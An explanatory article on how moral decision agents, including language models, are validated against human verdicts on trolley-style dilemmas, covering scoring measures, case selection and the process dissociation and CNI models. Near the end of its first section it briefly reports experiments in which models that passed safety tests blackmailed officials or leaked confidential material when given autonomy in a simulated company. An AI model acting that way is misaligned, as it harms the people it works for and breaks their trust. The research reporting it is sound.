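# Validating moral decision agents against human judgments on ethical dilemmas

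## What it means to validate a moral decision agent

A moral decision agent is a program that chooses or recommends an action when moral considerations conflict. It may be a few lines of code that apply a rule, a statistical model fitted to people's past choices, or a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. Researchers validate such an agent against human judgment by giving the agent and a group of people the same cases and comparing their answers. The result is usually a number, such as a percentage of agreement. It is harder to decide what to conclude about the agent from that number, and most of the difficulty already arises in the simplest cases that psychologists use.

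### The trolley cases

Psychologists typically define a moral dilemma as any situation that demands a trade-off between moral values, where gaining in one means losing in another. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane find this too broad. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and sees a child collapse on the way faces a trade-off, but an easy one. They reserve the term "genuine" dilemma for cases where there is a strong moral reason against every available action and where it is appropriate to feel torn. The distinction matters for validation because almost any agent would stop to help the child, so an agent that does has shown very little.

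Much of the research uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one or a few people would prevent greater harm to others. Two of these, the switch and footbridge cases, are the running example here. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put them to 70,000 website visitors in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. A man in blue standing by the tracks can flip a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will hit one person. In the footbridge case, the man stands on a bridge over the track, next to a large person whose body would slow the boxcar. If he pushes that person off, that person dies and the five live. The website asked, "What should the man in blue do?" The answer alone is a verdict, and the reason or principle someone offers for it is a rationale.

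*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) notes that philosophers designed cases like these so that the major moral theories would lead to different verdicts. Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. On this view, one death is better than five, so the man should flip the switch and, for the same reason, he should push. Deontology holds that certain duties, rules or rights constrain what people may do regardless of the consequences. A deontologist may refuse to push because pushing uses a person as a means to an end, and may also worry about flipping the switch, since that kills someone too.

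Researchers apply these labels to answers as well as theories. The consequentialist choice (often called "utilitarian" in psychology papers) is the option with the better overall outcome, and the deontological choice is the one that obeys the rule. Both labels describe the option rather than the chooser's motives, so a person can make the consequentialist choice without weighing consequences.

Most people don't follow either theory all the way. Averaged across countries, 81% of respondents in the study by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues chose to sacrifice the one person in the switch case, and 51% did so in the footbridge case. The number of deaths is the same in both, but on the footbridge the victim's death is the means of saving the five rather than a side effect, and saving them also requires personal force. The percentages need some caution because the respondents were volunteers and roughly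 a third of them were young, college-educated men. The ordering of the two cases is more reliable, since it held in every country in the dataset.

### The five steps of a study

To validate a moral decision agent, a researcher chooses dilemmas, collects human answers, runs the agent on the same dilemmas, scores how well its answers agree with the human ones, and draws a conclusion. The researcher could do this with just two dilemmas, the switch and footbridge versions of the trolley problem.

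Choosing dilemmas also means choosing which question to ask about them. Gawronski, Ng and Dale, in *Moral-Dilemma Judgments*, distinguish moral judgments ("is it acceptable to do X?") from moral decisions ("would you do X?") and cite evidence that different psychological processes may underlie the two. A researcher who asks people one question and the agent the other can't validly compare their answers.

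The human answers, or some summary of them, become the human reference. Here the researcher can borrow the published figures of 81% and 51%.

Both agents are invented for this example. The counting agent chooses the option with fewer deaths. The no-force agent does the same, except that it rejects any action that involves laying hands on someone. Both agents flip the switch, but only the counting agent pushes the man.

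Scoring is where the trouble starts. If the human reference is the majority verdict, the counting agent gets two cases out of two, because 51% is a majority, and the no-force agent gets one out of two. But suppose the researcher instead asks how often each agent agrees with a randomly chosen respondent. The counting agent agrees with 81% of people on the switch and 51% on the footbridge, an average of 66%. The no-force agent agrees with 81% and 49%, an average of 65%. The same answers from the same people make one agent look twice as good as the other, or make the two indistinguishable. In any country where slightly fewer than half would push, the majority score would put the no-force agent ahead. (Researchers have more refined measures, among them correlations and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.)

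A program that answered "act" to every question would also score perfectly against the majority, so the counting agent's perfect score does not show that it judges as people do.

### Three claims that agreement might support

The most modest conclusion is that the agent gives the same verdicts as people. A good score on a reasonable range of cases supports this, if the cases weren't used to build the agent. The conclusion applies only to those cases and others like them, and it can be true even of a program that always outputs "act", if the researcher happens to have picked cases where most people would act.

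A stronger claim is that the agent's verdicts change when people's verdicts change. Human support for the sacrifice drops by 30 percentage points between the switch and the footbridge. The counting agent's verdict stays the same. The no-force agent's verdict moves in the right direction but too far, from certain acceptance to certain refusal. Something similar happens with real systems. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which larger language models came close to aggregate human preferences about self-driving-car dilemmas but expressed them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form, whereas human answers were more graded.

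Testing for this requires cases that differ from one another in a single known respect, not just a longer list of dilemmas. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* includes a switch case with one workman on each track. Throwing the switch now saves nobody on balance, so the counting agent has no reason to throw it, but the program that always acts still will. The tests also need changes that don't affect human verdicts. Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, worked with Google DeepMind and others on a paper in *Nature* about such tests. According to the university's UAB Reporter (2026), the paper cites models that gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open response. Such a model could still get a respectable average score in whichever format the researcher used.

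The strongest claim is that the agent reaches its verdicts by a process similar to the human one, and matching shifts are not enough to show this. Another invented agent could count deaths but refuse whenever someone's death is the means of saving the others. It would give the same answers as the no-force agent on the switch and the footbridge, although it follows a different rule. A third case, the loop, which Awad, Dsouza and colleagues used, distinguishes the two agents. Flipping the switch sends the boxcar onto a side track that curves back toward the five, and only the body of the one person there stops it. Nobody has to push anyone, so the no-force agent acts. The other agent refuses because the death looks like a means, though many people find it hard to say whether it is intended or merely foreseen. People's approval of acting is 72%, between their approval in the switch and footbridge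 cases, which neither rule predicts by itself. Extra cases of this kind rule out some candidate processes but always leave others.

How people reach moral judgments isn't settled either. People who score high on measures of psychopathy make the consequentialist choice more often than others do. As Gawronski and colleagues say, it is hard to believe that they care more about the greater good; they may mind causing harm less. Methods such as process dissociation and the CNI model exist for this reason. They estimate the separate influences on a choice, and studies with the CNI model found such people less sensitive to consequences than others. Two people can therefore give the same verdict for different reasons, so a claim that an agent reasons "as people do" should specify which people and which process.

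For the agent, at least, other kinds of evidence are available. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels. Behavioural evidence comes from the answers alone. Representational evidence shows what information a model encodes internally, and mechanistic evidence shows whether the model uses that information, by altering it and observing the output. To show how far behaviour can mislead, they cite a study in which researchers trained models on records of taxi rides in Manhattan. The models learned to predict the next turn almost perfectly, yet their performance collapsed when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The street map implied by the models' predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. An agent could match human verdicts on familiar dilemmas in much the same way.

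Most published studies attempt only a modest form of validation. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with some reference standard. Only 28 tested whether judgments stay consistent across similar scenarios or repeated queries, and 33 elicited justifications. A justification is more informative than a verdict alone, but it is also model output and may not describe how the model reached its answer.

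The recent literature distinguishes moral performance from moral competence, which is easy to confuse with the distinction above. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) relays the worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without having stable commitments, which it calls a facsimile problem. Some of the pessimism about current models is probably overdone. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that when frontier models wrote rubrics for analysing moral cases, they captured 83–89% of the considerations in rubrics written by humans. But competence doesn't require a human-like process. A program could respond to all the right considerations through a process no human mind uses, and a program that faithfully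 reproduced human thinking would also reproduce human prejudices.

### Matching people and being right

All three claims describe how people judge, not how they ought to judge. The two can differ in practice, as Awad, Levine and colleagues show in *Computational ethics* with the rules for self-driving cars. A German commission set up in 2016 prohibited the use of victims' ages in deciding whom a car should save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. On this point, an agent that follows the commission's rule would score lower for agreement with the public than one that breaks it, but the score doesn't show which agent is better.

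The footbridge raises the same problem more sharply. The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that direct physical contact with the victim is morally irrelevant, and that people who refuse to push are reacting to it emotionally. If Greene is right, an agent that copies the human drop from 81% to 51% has copied a mistake, and the counting agent, which does not reproduce the drop, makes better moral judgments. Gawronski and colleagues doubt the psychological theory behind Greene's argument. Deontologists would say that using a person as a means matters whether or not anyone touches them. Data on people's answers cannot settle this disagreement.

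Widespread human agreement is surely decent evidence of moral truth sometimes; nearly everyone would stop for the collapsed child, and they'd be right. It is less reliable for dilemmas, because researchers choose them for being hard. Snoswell and colleagues argue that where reasonable people may reasonably disagree, there is often no single correct answer to serve as ground truth. Human verdicts also change over time. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues cite research finding that acceptance of the sacrifice in footbridge-type cases has risen over recent decades, so an agent that never changed could start or stop agreeing with people as one generation replaced another.

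### Why anyone would want the match

Even if agreement with human judgments doesn't show that an agent is right, there are other reasons to want it. These reasons call for different kinds of evidence, and a study that is vague about its purpose tends to use the standard that is easiest to meet.

One reason is to understand people. A program that specifies exactly how verdicts arise is a testable theory of moral judgment. Awad, Levine and colleagues describe one such theory, "universalization," in which the mind estimates how many people would want to do the same thing in the same position, works out what would happen if they all did it, and converts the result into a degree of acceptability. The aim is to model the process behind human judgment, so the theory has to predict people's verdicts in new situations, including verdicts that look like errors. An agent with better judgment than its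 human subjects would fail. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019) adds that any such theory must capture how people trade off consequentialist and deontological factors, which rules out the counting agent.

A researcher may instead want a substitute for human participants in experiments that would be difficult or expensive to run with people. The agent's process then matters less, but its answers need to vary as people's answers do. In a thousand runs of the footbridge dilemma, the counting agent pushes every time, whereas a usable substitute for the website's respondents should push about 510 times. If anyone plans to study the differences between people, that split should come from reproducing those differences. The substitute also has to match a named population, because Awad, Dsouza and colleagues found that countries differ in how far acceptance falls on the footbridge.

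The remaining, practical reason is that the public has to live with the agent's decisions. Awad, Levine and colleagues note that even a policy with a strong ethical case may not be feasible if the public rejects it wholesale. People therefore need to be able to accept the agent's decisions, even if they would have decided differently. An agent that sided with the 51% majority on the footbridge dilemma would disagree with almost half the respondents. Only 10 of the 69 papers in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues tested whether a verdict fell within acceptable bounds rather than whether it matched a particular reference. Designers may also depart from the raw human data on purpose. In work on allocating donor kidneys, researchers learn how much weight people give to features such as urgency, and can then adjust the system toward what people would choose without bias.

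Some projects pursue several of these aims at once. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) presents a model, tested on self-driving-car dilemmas, both as a description of how the human mind processes them and as a way for an AI agent to reach decisions. A good fit to human choices supports both uses, but the first also requires evidence about human mental processes, and the second requires evidence about how the agent behaves. A language model's conduct can differ greatly from what its test results suggest. Van Duijn and colleagues report experiments in which models that scored well on ordinary safety and judgment tests sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material when they had autonomy inside a simulated company and conflicting goals.

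## How the dilemmas are chosen and what they can distinguish

A researcher can tell two agents apart only with a dilemma that they would answer differently. The counting agent and the no-force agent give the same answer in every case like the switch, so more of those cases would not separate them, but one footbridge case would. Researchers therefore sort dilemmas by the features that might change a verdict, and what they can conclude about an agent depends on which of those features their cases vary.

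### Features that change verdicts

Joshua Greene and four colleagues proposed an influential way of sorting dilemmas in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001). In each of two experiments, nine people judged 60 dilemmas, some of them non-moral, in a brain scanner. Two coders had sorted the moral dilemmas into personal and impersonal groups, using three criteria for an "up close and personal" violation. The personal group included the footbridge dilemma, stealing one person's organs to give to five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. The impersonal group included the switch dilemma, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy likely to cause more deaths than its alternatives. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas, and people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to reject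 it.

These groups are too mixed for testing an agent. Flipping the switch and voting for the deadlier policy both count as impersonal, although the first leads to fewer deaths and the second to more. If an agent answers the two groups differently, it may be responding to physical closeness or just to the number of deaths. Greene and colleagues themselves called the distinction a "first cut".

*Pushing moral buttons* (2009), also by Greene and colleagues, isolates a narrower feature, personal force, which is present when a person's own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. The experiments separated personal force from touching the victim and from standing nearby, and found that it matters only when the person intends the harm. In one version, described in The Psychologist, a man accidentally knocks the victim off the bridge on his way to a switch. Participants judged him less harshly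 than a man who pushes on purpose. The no-force agent cannot represent that difference, but a researcher would discover this only by including both kinds of case.

In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene writes that personal force and the distinction between means and side effect together account for much of the variation across the best-known trolley cases, and that no theory known to him fits better. But they don't explain why people rate the loop case differently from versions of the footbridge case that use a switch instead of a push, even though in all of these the victim's body stops the trolley and nobody pushes anyone.

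Dilemmas also differ in whether the agent causes harm or lets it happen. Many people show an omission bias: they prefer harm that results from not acting to an equal or smaller harm caused by acting. Ritov and Baron, in *Protected values and omission bias* (1999), found in three experiments that this bias goes along with protected values, values that people think nobody should trade off against other goods. In their method, as described in *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008), opening a dam is the only way to save 20 species of fish upstream, but it will kill two species downstream. Participants said whether they would open the dam and the largest number of downstream species they would kill by doing so. Those who later said that killing fish is impermissible, however great the benefits, were counted as having a protected value.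 They were less likely to open the dam, and some would not cause the loss of even one species to save the 20.

Asking for the maximum number of species a respondent would sacrifice by opening the dam is much more informative than asking whether they would sacrifice two. The counting agent would sacrifice up to 19. A person who would stop at five also answers "yes" at two, so the yes-or-no question can't distinguish that person from the agent.

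It is less clear that protected values generally lead people to refuse. *Protected Values*, a later study of environmental scenarios, found that people with such values tended to prefer action because they felt obliged to act. A review, *Protected Values and Omission Bias as Deontological Judgments*, counters that protected values that require action are relatively rare, since a ban on omissions could create unlimited obligations. While this is disputed, a researcher can't take an agent's refusals as a sign that it has captured people's protected values.

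### Changing one feature of one case

An everyday example from *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* shows how much a single change can matter. Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park. To improve some of its facilities, she has to deprive residents of a beloved recreational space for a while. They would keep the space if she did not renovate, but she decides to go ahead.

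An agent that disapproves may be applying a rule against harming people for the sake of a benefit, or it may have judged that the residents' disappointment outweighs the better facilities, and the verdict alone can't distinguish the two.

In another version, the residents will lose the space whatever Noor does, because the city has ordered construction there. Her renovation brings the same improvements without harming them further. An agent that only weighs outcomes no longer has a reason to disapprove, so continued disapproval suggests that the agent is using something else, such as a rule. A change to approval would be harder to interpret, because a rule against causing harm might also stop applying when the harm will happen anyway.

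In a third version, the loss is avoidable again, but a colleague renovates the park and Noor fails to prevent it. The outcome for the residents is the same as in the original, so an agent that weighs outcomes should give its original answer. If the answer changes, the agent is probably distinguishing between doing and allowing, although this version also adds a second person who might take some of the blame.

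### Producing cases in bulk

Writing such variants by hand is slow. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) automated the process for dilemmas about self-driving cars. Their website showed visitors a car with failed brakes, along with the outcome of staying on course and the outcome of swerving, and asked, "What should the self-driving car do?" It collected 39.61 million decisions.

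The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern the characters: humans or pets, more or fewer of them, young or old, male or female, fit or less fit, and of higher or lower social status. The other three are whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Visitors saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other 12 came from about 26 million possibilities, two for each of the six character factors. The program set the remaining three factors at random every time.

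This randomisation lets the researchers estimate each factor's influence separately. They take the probability that visitors spare characters with some feature and subtract the probability that they spare characters with the opposite feature, averaging over the other factors. For young against old, the difference is 0.49. Exactly one of the two groups survives each dilemma, so the probabilities sum to 1, which means visitors spared the young about 75% of the time. Reluctance to swerve can't explain this, because the young were as likely to be in the car's path as out of it.

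The design is easy to reuse, and *The moral machine experiment on large language models* generated 50,000 scenarios from it. But the design has large gaps. An average preference for the young of 0.49 does not show whether that preference weakens when, for example, the young are jaywalking. The scenarios also treat every death as certain, which is unrealistic for a car. No scenario involves using a victim's body to stop the vehicle, so the nearly 40 million decisions provide no direct evidence about the difference between the switch and footbridge dilemmas.

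*Procedural Dilemma Generation* builds its dilemmas from diagrams of cause and effect. When the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which brings about the good, whereas a side effect is a harm that the action causes separately from the good. The researchers can also add an outside cause that makes the harm inevitable, or replace the harmful action with a failure to prevent harm. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, filled in the details of 50 stories. A program then assembled those details into eight versions of each story, one for every combination of the three features, giving 400 items.

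GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately and supervised that stage.

They then checked a sample of ten stories with people. In the first experiment, 80 participants rated how good or bad the events in the stories were on a scale from 1 to 7. The aim was to check that mild harms came with mild benefits and severe harms with large ones, so that severity would not obscure the effects of the other features. The ratings followed the intended levels, and the means and side-effect versions did not differ credibly. In the second experiment, 100 other participants read only the mild stories and judged whether the action was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Each item received 20 ratings.

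The features had weak effects. On the rating scale, people judged harm an estimated 0.09 points less permissible when it was a means than when it was a side effect, and 0.24 points less permissible when it was avoidable than when it was inevitable. For acting versus failing to prevent harm, the paper's text reports no credible effect, but its list of estimates shows people rating the action 0.08 points more permissible than the omission, with a credible interval that excludes zero. The researchers had predicted that people would rate the action less permissible. They suspect that their varied stories gave people other things to think about. For instance, readers may assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

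The weak effects make these items less useful for validation. An agent that ignored the difference between means and side effects would lose very little agreement with people here, but the same omission would be obvious on the footbridge dilemma. The human checks also covered only 10 of the 50 stories.

### How selection decides the score

The choice of cases can decide which agent scores higher. Suppose a researcher tests a hypothetical agent that always refuses to do the harmful act on ten cases like the footbridge. In each case, acting would save more lives but break a rule, and 70% of people refuse. The refusing agent matches the majority in all ten cases and agrees with 70% of individual answers, while the counting agent never matches the majority and agrees with 30% of individual answers.

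Suppose the researcher adds ten cases like the switch, where 80% of people act. Each agent then matches the majority in ten of the 20 cases. Average agreement with individuals falls to 45% for the refusing agent and rises to 55% for the counting agent, so their ranking reverses although neither agent has changed. Some psychologists guard against this by varying norms and consequences independently, so that the rule sometimes requires the action and the action sometimes makes things worse. The Moral Machine's randomisation gives similar protection. Awad and colleagues found only a weak preference for staying on course, so an agent that never swerved would match just over half of the decisions.

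Wording and presentation also affect people's judgments. Bartels wrote 14 dilemmas in which six people die unless one comes to harm, then made two variants of each. One described the harmful act more vividly, and the other raised the number at risk to 20. He found that people gave more deontological answers when a case drew attention to the broken rule, and fewer when it drew attention to the consequences. He also studied policy decisions that either did harm to prevent a greater harm or let the greater harm happen. When participants judged a harmful decision by itself, their approval depended partly on the moral rules they endorsed. When they judged both decisions together, their approval depended on the total harm, but not on whether the harm was done or allowed. A researcher who shows people one option and the agent two may therefore find a disagreement caused entirely by the format.

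### What a forced choice leaves out

Most sacrificial dilemmas offer two options, and many people may want neither. Bigman and Gray (2020) tested this in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, using questions based on the Moral Machine. When participants in the United States and Britain had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. A second group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. An agent that always saved women would agree with most of the first group and almost none of the second.

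The Moral Machine's creators replied that the wording had made equality attractive, because only the other two options used the word "kill". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. The creators also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had used sliders to set how much each factor should matter, with equality at the midpoint. Equality was the most common setting for gender, but most visitors still favoured the young. The missing equality option therefore seems to matter a great deal for some features and much less for others.

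The trolley cases do not allow a compromise. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, wrote a war dilemma that does. Country A is certain to defeat country B. If A fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it kills 4 million civilians by bombing, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. A smaller bombing campaign saves about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The counting agent would kill all 4 million civilians and an agent with an absolute rule against attacking civilians would kill none, but participants could also choose a number in between.

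The study had 1,745 participants, who each answered 21 versions with different numbers, then answered them again after the study changed whether the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. Six of the versions offered only the two extremes. 71% of participants chose a compromise at least once, and those who did chose one in an average of 8.8 of the 15 versions that allowed it.

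These answers were not careless. Guzmán and colleagues counted contradictions, where one choice implies that a solution is more right than another and a later choice implies the reverse. In the baseline condition, 59% of the compromisers never contradicted themselves, while simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61 contradictions. Participants also, on average, saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and a smaller share when the soldiers had volunteered. Someone who always clicked the middle option would look fairly consistent too, but would not show either shift.

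Researchers disagree about what the compromises imply about the mind. The study challenged Greene's theory that an emotional alarm and deliberate reasoning compete to produce a moral judgment. Greene responded that the theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that it still can't explain compromises that obey the axioms of rational choice. The compromises are a problem for validation whichever side is right. If a study offers only the extremes, it records someone who would spare half the civilians as wanting to kill all of them or none, and an agent with an absolute rule may match that record perfectly. Varying the numbers recovers some of the lost information. Even in the six forced versions, more people chose to sacrifice the civilians as each death saved more soldiers, whereas an agent with an absolute rule would not change its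 choice.

### The cases in published evaluations

Studies of language models still rely heavily on constructed cases. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers and found that 54% used artificial dilemmas, 35% used staged everyday scenarios and only 20% used real-world cases (some papers used more than one kind). The datasets ranged from eight medical vignettes to more than 97,000 trolley variants, and 96% of the papers used a fixed set of cases. A newer model may have been trained on the cases in a fixed set and may be repeating answers from its training data.

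Nearly all the papers also gave the model a scenario with the morally relevant features already picked out, which the survey calls "moral packaging". Noor's story, for example, opens with the statement that she faces a moral dilemma, then gives the benefit, the harm and what would happen if she did nothing. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1%. By their count, only one paper made models extract the relevant details from a raw stream of information, and only three tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information before judging.

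The human participants usually read the same tidy text as the agent, so packaging doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it does narrow what the comparison covers. An agent could agree with people on all 400 generated items and still fail to notice, when given the plans for the park, that the residents were about to lose something.

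## How people are classified as consequentialist or deontological

Researchers may want to compare an agent with one kind of person, for example to test whether an agent that weighs outcomes agrees best with people who also weigh them. To do this, they first need to classify each person by ethical orientation, a lasting tendency to give weight to outcomes or to rules. They usually base this on a few dozen answers at most.

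The simplest method is to count how often a person accepts the harm in sacrificial dilemmas. Someone who accepts it in seven of ten dilemmas gets a consequentialist score of 70%. Psychologists have used this score in many studies, but it has two flaws, as Dale and Gawronski explain in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* (2022).

In these dilemmas, the answer that favours the better outcome also breaks the rule, so a high score alone doesn't show whether someone cares strongly about outcomes or cares little about rules.

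Favouring the better outcome also nearly always means acting. Dale and Gawronski imagine two participants who get the same score because both would pull the lever in the switch case. Participant A would pull it to save five people but not to save only one. Participant B, like the program that always acts, would pull it either way.

### Process dissociation

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, adapted a method from memory research called process dissociation to separate concern for outcomes from concern for rules. They wrote each dilemma in two versions. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, reproduce one in which a young mother carrying a child falls in front of a car, and the driver can miss them only by swerving into an old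 lady. Swerving leads to the better outcome but breaks the rule against harming people, so psychologists call this version incongruent. In the congruent version, a group of children stands in the old lady's place. Swerving would now do more harm than it prevents, so outcomes and the rule both favour staying on course.

The method treats each answer as the result of up to two steps. With probability U, the person judges by outcomes. If that doesn't happen, the person follows the rule with probability D and rejects the harm. A person who does neither accepts the harm. In a congruent dilemma, judging by outcomes and following the rule both lead to rejection, so:

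p(reject harm, congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

In an incongruent dilemma, a person who judges by outcomes accepts the harm. Only the rule leads to rejection:

p(reject harm, incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the incongruent probability from the congruent one leaves U, and dividing the incongruent probability by (1 − U) gives D:

U = p(reject harm, congruent) − p(reject harm, incongruent)

D = p(reject harm, incongruent) / (1 − U)

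Suppose one person rejects the harm in 85% of congruent dilemmas and 45% of incongruent ones. Their U is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40, and their D is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. A second person also rejects the harm in 45% of incongruent dilemmas, but in only 55% of congruent ones, so their U is 0.10 and their D is 0.50. The simple count uses only incongruent dilemmas, so it would give both people a consequentialist score of 55%. Process dissociation suggests that the second person cares less about both outcomes and rules.

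(The formula for D fails for a person who answers exactly as the counting agent would. U is then 1, and D is zero divided by zero, because outcomes have decided every answer and there is no way to tell what the person would have done about the rule.)

There is decent evidence that U and D measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that cognitive load, which ties up some of a person's mental capacity, lowered U without changing D, and that an attempt to increase empathy raised D without changing U. Ludwig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 40 studies that found a correlation of 0.10 between U and D. If concern for outcomes and concern for rules were opposite ends of one scale, the correlation would be strongly negative.

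It is less clear what U and D measure. In three experiments, Ludwig and colleagues varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and in two of them also whether the person inflicted it directly. Harm as a means and direct harm both raised D, as expected, but they also lowered U. If U measured only concern for outcomes, one would not expect it to fall, since these features change how the harm comes about rather than how much good it does. D may reflect an emotional aversion to harming people, a considered moral principle, or both. Gawronski and colleagues cite research in which more reflective people scored higher on both U and D, so a high D does not necessarily mean that someone hasn't thought about the dilemma.

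### The CNI model

Process dissociation correctly gives participant B a U of zero, because B never rejects the harm. It handles someone who never acts less well, giving them a D of 1, like a perfect rule-follower, even if they just dislike interfering.

Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Consequences, norms, and generalized inaction in moral dilemmas* (2017), therefore added dilemmas in which the rule requires action. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, describe two versions of one example. In the standard version, a surgeon could kill a patient and use the organs to save several others. In the reversed version, another surgeon is about to do this and the participant can intervene. The norm against killing favours action there, but more people would die if the participant intervened. In congruent dilemmas, the sacrifice would bring only a lesser benefit,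 so consequences and norms favour the same choice.

In the resulting CNI model, a person judges by consequences with probability C. Otherwise, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither happens, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The last column of the table gives the probability of acting for someone with a C of 0.3, an N of 0.5 and an I of 0.6.

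| The norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids action | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| Forbids action | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| Requires action | Greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.79 |
| Requires action | Smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.49 |

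In the ordinary sacrificial dilemma (top row), this person acts 44% of the time. In 30% of all cases the person acts because the benefits are greater, and in 14% the person happens to act when neither consequences nor the norm decides the matter.

Data could contradict the model's prediction that making the benefits greater than the costs raises the probability of acting by the same amount, C, whether the norm forbids or requires action. In the example, the probability rises by 0.30 in both cases.

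The extra dilemmas can considerably change how a person is classified. People high in psychopathy look like consequentialists in ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, but the extra dilemmas show that they are less sensitive to both consequences and norms. Gawronski and colleagues add that they are more willing to act in general. In this respect they resemble participant B.

Substituting the CNI probabilities into the process dissociation formulas gives U = C and D = N + (1 − N)I. The person in the table would get a D of 0.80 even though their N is only 0.50, because D also measures reluctance to act.

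Research on stress seems to fit this. *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* reports that people under more stress had a slightly higher D, a result just short of statistical significance, and no difference in U. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived Stress and Society-Wide Moral Judgment*, explain that the CNI analysis attributed the main difference to a stronger preference for inaction. A researcher with one instrument might call the stressed participants more deontological, and a researcher with the other might call them more passive. (Chen and colleagues' own survey muddies things further. More stress went with lower sensitivity to norms and higher sensitivity to consequences, the reverse of what they had predicted.)

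The findings on cognitive load are harder to reconcile. In CNI studies, load increased the preference for inaction and left sensitivity to consequences unchanged. If those were its only effects, load should have raised D in Conway and Gawronski's experiment, but it lowered U instead. Different labels alone can't explain this conflict.

### Whether a preference for inaction is deontological

Baron and Goodwin deny that reluctance to act is separate from deontology. Many deontological rules are prohibitions, and a person who consistently followed "first, do no harm" would look biased against action in the data. They cite an earlier experiment in which many people opposed a vaccine whose side effects would cause half as many deaths as the disease it prevented. If reluctance to act caused this opposition, Baron and Goodwin would say that the reluctance made people non-utilitarian. They define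 deontology as anything that systematically opposes utilitarian choices, because they want to know why outcomes are sometimes worse than they could be.

Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that a preference for inaction may reflect a general aversion to causing harm. But the preference in their model also covers cases where a norm requires action. If someone could prevent a killing with little downside for anyone, standing by would not obviously avoid harm. They also report that when a dilemma involves participants more personally, sensitivity to norms falls while the preference for inaction rises, which suggests that the two are distinct.

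This is partly a dispute over the meaning of "deontological", but it affects who is classified as a deontologist. A person who always refuses to act is a deontologist under Baron and Goodwin's definition but not under the CNI model.

Baron and Goodwin's objections to the dilemmas themselves are more damaging. They argue that the norm against killing is much stronger than the norm for stopping someone else from killing, so the reversed dilemmas change more than the direction of the action. Stopping a colleague may also provoke retaliation or undermine a chain of authority, and the colleague may know something the participant doesn't.

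Participants may also disagree with the researchers about which norm applies. In one dilemma, paying a ransom would save a journalist from guerrillas, who would spend the money on weapons and kill many more people. The researchers treat approving the payment as following a norm. Someone who refuses because they think one should never give in to kidnappers is also following a norm, but the model would count the refusal as evidence that they are not. Baron and Goodwin asked participants in their own experiments to judge the norms and the consequences, and concluded that such disagreements largely explain the original results.

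Baron and Goodwin continued this argument in a second article, which responded to a reply from Gawronski and colleagues. The CNI model depends on what they call "perverse" answers, which go against both consequences and norms. The 14% of actions in the second row of the table are an example. If a person never gave such answers, C or N would have to equal 1, and the model could not estimate I. Baron and Goodwin argue that perverse answers come from ambiguous dilemmas, and that a trait like psychopathy may change how people interpret the ambiguity rather than how much they care about consequences or norms.

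Ambiguous cases are easy to find. *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others* describes a process dissociation dilemma in which townspeople are hiding from soldiers and a baby among them is about to cry. In the congruent version, smothering the baby would save them from forced labour. The researchers assume that the baby's death is the worse outcome, but a participant could accept it because of the consequences for the whole town.

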